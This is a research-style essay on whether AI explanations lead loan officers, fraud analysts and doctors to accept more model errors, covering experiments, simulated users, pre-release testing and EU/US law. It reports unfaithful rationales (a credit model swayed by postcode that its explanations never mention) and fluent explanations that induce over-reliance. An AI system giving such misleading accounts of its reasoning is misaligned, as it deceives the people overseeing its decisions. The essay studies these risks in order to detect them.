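Participants who did five biographies at a time, at least an hour apart, accepted wrong answers no less often than those who did one long run. Some of them found the many sessions annoying, so this may not have been a fair test of whether the long run was to blame. There were also only about 12 people for each combination of session type and explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave open whether people got tired or came to trust an AI that was usually right.

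If people accept more of an AI's mistakes late in an experiment because they are tired, long experiments exaggerate the risk for a doctor who consults an AI twice a day, but not for a loan officer with sixty files to finish. If the cause is growing trust, these experiments may understate the risk for both, since staff use a system for far longer than an hour. The bank can at least match the number and pace of decisions in its test to a normal working day, and check whether officers accept more mistakes towards the end.

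A drop in effort isn't always harmful. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes experiments in which people could correct the features a model had recognised. They made fewer corrections as the session went on, but when the model had recognised a feature wrongly, participants without expert training kept making about two per case.

People may also choose which explanations to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants' attention to an explanation depended on how surprising the AI's suggestion was. If people skim the explanations of suggestions they expected, an officer who makes the same mistake as the model may miss the line that would have revealed it.

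### Fraud analysts with real cases

An experiment can also mislead by simplifying the job. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a retailer's model was unsure about. The study reported that explanations made their decisions more accurate. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues gave the same analysts purchases they had not seen before and made the task more like their work.

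In the first experiment, half the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts could only approve or decline them. The second experiment kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. It also measured money lost instead of relying on accuracy. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase price, and a declined legitimate purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price. With 15% fraud, someone who approved everything would be 85% accurate, more accurate than the analysts were under any condition, but would catch no fraud.

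The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. The last five rows of the table list what they saw in addition to the model's risk score.

| What analysts saw with the purchase details | Money lost, as a share of possible revenue | Average time | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 48.6% |
| Model's risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38.4% |
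| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 29.9% |

The benefit of explanations had disappeared. None of the three real methods significantly changed how much money was lost, and placebo explanations did about as well. Two of the methods made analysts significantly slower. (The times include an assumed ten minutes for each purchase passed to a senior colleague, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved but only a small part of the time that explanations added.)

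Analysts caught about ten percentage points less fraud with explanations than with the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so this could be chance, but a larger study should look for this kind of harm. But analysts said they were sure of more of their decisions with real explanations (27% to 36%) than with the score alone (24%). Practice probably doesn't explain this rise, because confidence fell back when the random and irrelevant features appeared at the end.

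Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which one removed the benefit. Switching the measure from accuracy to money can't be the only reason, since accuracy was also about the same with and without explanations. The order of the conditions may have affected the results, because all three analysts went through them in the same sequence.

Even this experiment was easier than the real job. One analyst found it much less stressful, because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available. The analysts also said they normally get regular feedback on their mistakes. The experiment therefore can't show how explanations work under heavy time pressure, or whether people learn to use them better with feedback.

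### Simulated users

The retailer's fraud team had only three analysts, so it couldn't run a larger test. Some researchers test explanations on software instead of people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on the same information participants would see, then tested it on new questions. If the model can't learn to answer the questions from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the information people need.

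The comparison between simulated users and people covered three tasks. The table shows some of the results. In each, the simulated user was trained or tested on as much data as the published comparisons allow.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's answer | None | 89% | 71% |
| | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Say whether increasing one feature would raise the model's output | None | 60% | 49% |
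| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | LIME | Nearly 100% | 69% |
| Tell whether the training data had a particular fault | None | 67% | 41% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67% |

The simulated user correctly picked out the explanations that helped people most. It also scored far higher than they did, because it has none of their habits or biases. On the second task, SHAP slightly helped the simulated user, while people did slightly worse with it than with no explanation. That difference could be chance, since each group had only 20 people, but this kind of simulation could not have predicted it.

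Like the ideal loan officer described earlier, such a simulated user shows how much useful information an explanation contains, but not whether a fluent rationale will lead a real officer to a bad decision. Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the test.

Language models might do better because they learn from human writing and could pick up human weaknesses along with human knowledge. Researchers already use them as stand-ins for people. *ConSim* (2025) used them to compare explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people, but acknowledges that they don't replace human studies.

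*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) ran adapted versions of five human experiments on 14 language models and checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results did. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, average agreement was 0.65 overall and 0.67 for the experiment on reliance.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The reliance experiment compared only three conditions, which can be ranked in six ways. Three of those rankings score 0.5 or more, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would reach 0.5 half the time. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5. The conditions were no AI, AI with highlights, and AI with similar examples. None showed the AI's answer without an explanation, so we can't tell from the result whether simulated users respond to the explanation itself as people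 do.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a simulation will get the direction of an effect right if its error changes by less than the size of the real effect. Suppose an explanation raises officers' acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 55%. If a language model simulating the officers goes from 70% to 75%, it is 20 points too high with and without the explanation, but it still shows a rise of five points. If it goes from 70% to 68%, its error shrinks from 20 points to 13. That seven-point change is larger than the real effect, so the simulation shows a fall instead of a rise. Running the simulation thousands of times would make that wrong result more precise without correcting it.

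Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, measured errors of this kind. They used a human study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers covered five subjects and expressed three levels of certainty. In college mathematics, for example, people relied on the AI 14.6% of the time when the wording was weak and 90.1% of the time when it was strong.

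The best simulated user was off by 22.5 percentage points on average on these rates, and by 8.3 points on the differences between subjects. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points on those differences. Wang and Hu calculated that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. The study also varied the wording of answers, not explanations.

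Simulated people are a particularly poor guide to differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four language models on survey questions. All four exaggerated these differences and predicted individuals' answers no better than simple baselines did. So a bank should not rely on simulated officers to find out whether older and younger staff respond differently to an explanation.

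*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues more broadly that language models can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. A new kind of explanation could be such a situation, and it is also where a developer would most want a prediction. The bank could use simulated users to narrow ten designs down to two, but it would still need to test those two with real officers to find out whether either is safe. Guo and colleagues describe an explanation's behavioural value as the effect of giving it to human decision-makers.

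### Explanations after months of use

Few experiments have tested explanations during people's normal work. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports one that ran at a public employment agency in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor saw a model's rating of that person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. The counsellor could keep or change the rating, and then reported how confident they were in it. In three randomly chosen job centres out of six, counsellors also saw the six features with the most influence on the model's output.

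Counsellors became relatively more confident when those features matched what they already considered strong causes of unemployment. This is evidence from outside the laboratory that explanations can persuade by agreeing with people's beliefs. But greater confidence doesn't show that counsellors accepted more wrong ratings. Six job centres is also a small number to randomise, although Wan and colleagues think differences between centres are highly unlikely to explain the result.

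A long trial should also separate people's first reaction to an explanation from what they do once they are used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. It proposes a design in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times.

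The bank could use this design to test explanations by showing every officer the model's answer but only some officers the explanation. The figures below are invented results from the sixth month.

| Officers' experience with explanations | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Have never seen them | 50% |
| Are seeing them for the first time | 58% |
| Have seen them for six months | 52% |

The immediate effect is a rise of 8 percentage points, which habituation reduces to 2 in the long term. Officers may have learned to spot bad explanations, or they may have stopped reading them. If the long-term rise were 16 points instead, habituation would have doubled the harm, but a one-day experiment would still show a rise of 8. Removing the explanations after months of use would show whether officers had gained or lost skill.

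Showing explanations on a random half of each officer's files wouldn't work, because what an officer learns from one file can affect how they handle the next, even if the next has no explanation. Wang and Baiocchi show that this kind of trial gives biased estimates when people become more trusting, tire of alerts, or gradually learn when to rely on the system.

No published experiment appears to have followed staff for months, alongside a comparison group that saw only the AI's answers, to test whether explanations change how many wrong answers staff accept. There is also no direct evidence on how quickly staff stop reading explanations or how deadlines affect this. The fraud experiment provides only indirect evidence. Analysts were slowest with the first kind of explanation they saw and faster with later kinds. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest this was because the analysts got better at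 ignoring explanations. One analyst said they worked much faster because they stopped using explanations that made no sense. Another checked each explanation carefully but expected to speed up as they came to trust the explanations more.

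## What should be checked before release, and what do rules require?

A bank can reject many bad explanations without running an experiment, because cheaper checks can show that an explanation has no clear purpose, has little room to improve decisions, or misstates why the model refused someone. But only a test with loan officers can show whether an explanation makes them accept more of the model's mistakes. The table lists six steps in the order a bank would take them, with rough guesses at their cost.

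| Step | Cost | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List likely harms by user and use | Days | Explanations with no clear purpose | Harms nobody thought of |
| Estimate how much an explanation could help | Days to weeks | Tasks where decisions can hardly improve | Any harm |
| Check faithfulness and privacy | Weeks, mostly computing | Known kinds of false reason and data leak | How people read the explanation |
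| Run a controlled experiment | Months and hundreds of officers | Harm above a limit set in advance | Effects of long use |
| Hold a limited pilot | Months, with real customers | Severe problems in daily work | Small harms |
| Monitor after release | Continuous | Nothing in advance, but it can catch later problems | Slow or rare harms |

The loan example can illustrate all six steps. The bank's model handles 10,000 applications a year and gets 80% of them right, and a language model writes a rationale for the loan officer. The bank's results below are invented.

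### Listing harms and stating limits

The bank first writes down who will read the rationale, what they will do with it, and how that could go wrong. Anik and Bunt suggest a list that matches common goals to known pitfalls, such as over-reliance when the goal is to raise trust. They also recommend asking what could go wrong if an explanation works too well. The bank answers that officers might follow wrong refusals and stop opening payslips.

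The bank should also state what the rationale is not for. Anik and Bunt call these non-goals and propose warning labels that state an explanation's purpose, limits and risks. The bank's label might say that the rationale summarises the model's reasons and does not show that the decision is correct or fair. They also want explanations to show at least one sensible next step. An officer who reads "low income" could get buttons to open the payslip or send the file to a colleague.

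People might overlook these labels. Anik and Bunt did not test them, but in their experiment on training-data explanations, participants read some parts of the detailed versions and overlooked others.

No list of pitfalls will be complete, because some appear only when people use an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl, for example, describe people's misplaced faith in a robot's numbers. Anik and Bunt's proposed register of pitfalls would at least help teams look for problems that earlier teams had found.

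### How much could an explanation help?

Guo and colleagues define three quantities a developer can use to help decide whether an explanation is worth testing. R is again the best expected score an ideal reasoner can reach with the information in brackets.

theoretic value = R(case details) − R(overall odds only)

human-complementary value = R(case details) − R(people's decisions without the explanation)

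behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

The theoretic value is how much anyone could gain by telling cases apart. The human-complementary value is how much of that gain people are still missing. The behavioural value is the explanation's actual effect, which only an experiment can measure.

In a medical example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor with a patient's records and chest X-ray decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering it always scores 0.5. A doctor who knew only how common the disease was would average about 0.5. The researchers estimated from hospital data that an ideal reasoner with the patients' details would score about 0.12 more, a gain of roughly 25%. This gain leaves room for an explanation to help, and because it doesn't depend on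 the type of explanation, a hospital could calculate it before designing one.

This calculation is difficult for X-rays because no two are identical, so a reasoner that memorised each image and its outcome would look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar cases and checked that the reasoner did about as well on cases it had not learned from.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the biopsy decisions captured almost none of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues derived these decisions by applying a set of rules to radiologists' written reports instead of having doctors make them, so the result may be due more to the rules than to doctors' judgment.

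Guo and colleagues also compared four kinds of explanation: SHAP, LIME, and two that showed similar cases. None added much to the simulated decisions by itself. An explanation would therefore have to help mainly by getting doctors to make better use of the patient's data. They did not measure this behavioural value in the example, so we don't know whether any of the four explanations would do that.

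The bank can make the same estimate from past loans. Approving everyone would be right for 70% of applicants, and an ideal reasoner with the files would be right for 86%, so the theoretic value is 16 points. The bank then asks some officers to decide past cases with the model's answer but no rationale, and they are right 82% of the time. If an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than copy them, the human-complementary value is 4 points, which is the most that a rationale based only on the file could add to the officers' accuracy.

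If the gap had been half a point, the bank could have stopped here, unless it wanted the rationale for another purpose, such as handling appeals. The result also depends on how the bank scores decisions. If managers disagree about how much worse a bad loan is than a lost customer, they can repeat the calculation for a range of costs and use the lowest value, as Guo and colleagues suggest.

### Faithfulness and privacy

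The bank next runs the computer checks described earlier. When it changes only the postcode in 1,000 refused applications, the model approves 40 of them, far more than after trivial edits. None of the rationales had mentioned postcode. Rewriting the rationales would not make the model fair, so the bank removes postcode from the model, looks for other features that could stand in for it, and repeats the check.

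An early version of the screen also showed officers three similar past borrowers. The privacy check shows that an officer could recognise some of them, so the bank drops this feature.

### Release, change or withhold?

The bank now randomly assigns about 440 officers to see the model's answer alone and another 440 to see it with the rationale. It applies the earlier limit of a 5-point rise in accepted wrong answers.

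With the rationale, officers accept 93% of right answers instead of 90%, and 57% of wrong answers instead of 50%. Overall accuracy rises from 82% to 83%, so the behavioural value is 1 point out of a possible 4. But the 95% interval for the increase in wrong answers accepted is 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so the rationale fails the test even though overall accuracy improves.

The bank could withhold the rationale from officers, or show it only when the model is confident. Suppose the model is confident about 6,000 of the 10,000 applications and right about 90% of those, compared with 65% of the rest. If the rationale sways officers equally in both groups, a year's results would look like this:

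| Model's confidence | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (5,400 right, 600 wrong) | 162 | 42 | +120 |
| Low (2,600 right, 1,400 wrong) | 78 | 98 | −20 |
| All applications | 240 | 140 | +100 |

Selective display would produce 20 more correct decisions than showing every rationale, and would reduce the extra accepted mistakes from 140 to 42. It works here because the rationale helps on balance only where the model is right more than 7/(7 + 3), or 70%, of the time, and only its confident answers are that accurate.

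The bank still has to test the new design, because officers may respond differently when rationales appear only sometimes. They might take a missing rationale as a useful warning, or treat every rationale they see as a guarantee. Suppose a second experiment, with new officers, finds that accepted mistakes rise by 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to +4.5. The whole interval is below the limit, so the bank can pilot the new design. If the new design had also failed, the bank should have withheld the rationale from officers.

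### A weaker case for selective display in medicine

Khanna and colleagues recommend selective explanations in medicine, but their figures don't support the size of the benefit they report. Explaining everything to everyone raised accuracy by 3.3 points. They calculate that explaining only the AI's more confident answers would raise it by 4.4 points, and that explaining answers only to less competent students would raise it by 4.7.

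The two larger figures are gains per explained case. The confidence rule would explain only 52% of cases, and the competence rule would cover only half of the students. Averaged over all cases, each rule gains between 2.3 and 2.4 points, which is less than the gain from explaining everything. (The paper's estimates in dollars are also 100 times too small for the inputs it gives, though this doesn't change the ranking.)

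The confidence rule performs poorly because the AI's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases above the threshold and, by implication, about 72% of those below it. Withholding explanations for the cases below the threshold would therefore remove more help than harm.

The rule could still be better if a lost point matters more than about twice as much as a gained one. It would reduce the average loss from explanations of wrong advice from 1.3 points to 0.3, and the average gain from explanations of right advice from 4.6 to 2.6. But Khanna and colleagues only simulated these rules, so nobody in their experiment knew that explanations would appear selectively. A developer should first check how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, then test the selective display itself.

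### Pilot and monitoring

In the pilot, the bank randomly chooses some branches to see the selective rationales, while the others see only the model's answers. It also plants mistakes in some files, which a supervisor corrects before any customer gets a decision. With 50 planted mistakes a month in each group, the difference in the share caught has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points after one month and about 8 after six. The pilot can therefore reveal a severe problem, but it is too imprecise to replace the experiment.

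The bank should set its stopping rules in advance, so that managers can't explain away a bad result. It might stop the pilot immediately if a rationale reveals another customer's data. It might also pause if, in any month, branches with rationales accept planted mistakes at least 25 percentage points more often than branches without them. Even if rationales made no difference, chance would cause this pause in about 4% of six-month pilots, or more often if branches differ a lot.

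After release, the bank can show a few randomly chosen officers the answer without an explanation, to track the long-term effect of explanations. It should repeat the faithfulness and privacy checks whenever the loan model or the language model changes. Anik and Bunt suggest regular reviews for pitfalls, similar to privacy or accessibility reviews, and audits of how explanations work under conditions such as time pressure. The results would go into the shared register.

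### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The article does not require a reason with every answer, although Khanna and colleagues describe it as a mandate for universal explanations. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) noted in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the Act gave no measurable threshold for transparency.

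Article 14 comes closest to addressing over-reliance. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness is a weak standard, because an officer can know about over-reliance and still accept more mistakes when a rationale sounds good. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance. These could include how often people accept wrong answers, but the Act doesn't require this.

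Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. This right also covers decisions a person makes using the AI's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal.

These duties do not all apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to European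 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

The amendments did not change Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines that category doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so it is unclear whether someone refused credit can already use it. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the December 2027 date, unless their design later changes significantly.

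The amendments make two other changes that affect explanations, both set out in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text. The European Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 for some regulated products if other product laws give at least equal protection. A new Article 4a lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help a bank check whether its rationales lead officers to make more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

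Applicants already have a separate right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

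The court required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A plausible rationale that cites reasons the model did not use would probably fail that test. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If trade secrets are at stake, a court can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, so it may not help an applicant if an officer genuinely made the decision.

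### What US law requires

American lenders have a clearer duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Chung and colleagues think this rule is workable because it covers a narrow activity, and argue that it bars lenders from using any model whose main reasons they can't identify.

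A 2016 law called the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. This condition only helps determine which software is exempt, although Khanna and colleagues describe the FDA as requiring interpretability for medical AI. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, so a chest X-ray model would count as a device whatever explanations came with it.

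The table shows how these rules stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Must there be an explanation? | Must anyone test its effect on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 for credit, August 2028 for regulated products | The output must be interpretable, but not every answer needs a reason | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | People overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output | Not specifically |
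| AI Act, Article 86 | Since August 2026, but perhaps with little effect until December 2027 | Yes, if the affected person asks | No |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Yes | Yes, for automated decisions, if the person asks | No, but the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | Yes, with specific reasons for a refusal | No |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | Yes | Only if the developer wants the exemption | No |

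### Should explanations be compulsory?

A duty to explain can protect applicants even if explanations don't make officers more accurate. If the bank has recorded someone's income wrongly, that person can't correct it without learning that income decided the case. Courts and regulators can also check the stated reasons against the model. If banks could choose when to explain, they could stay silent about the refusals that are hardest to defend. Khanna and colleagues accept that transparency helps with audits, bias detection and appeals.

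Their case for conditional explanations concerns professionals who are still deciding, when a persuasive reason for a wrong answer can do harm. The two cases are largely compatible because they concern different readers. A bank could record faithful reasons for every decision and give them to applicants, but show officers a rationale only when its tests support doing so. Article 14 makes it harder to withhold rationales from officers, because they must be able to interpret the output. The bank could let officers open the rationale after making a first decision, but it would have to test that design too.

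Chung and colleagues fear that rules requiring explanations will become a box-ticking exercise that gives a false sense of security. A bank could comply with every rule in the table and still use a rationale that makes its officers accept more of the AI's mistakes. Khanna and colleagues propose that regulators require randomised trials showing that explanations improve decisions in the setting where people will use them. This requirement is the strongest part of their proposal because it doesn't depend on their estimates for selective display.

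Trials would be expensive, however. Few banks could recruit 880 officers, so either the duty would have to fall on the companies that sell the models, or several banks would have to be allowed to share a trial. The duty should cover only explanations meant to help someone make a decision. An applicant's right to know why the bank refused them shouldn't depend on whether the same text makes loan officers more accurate.
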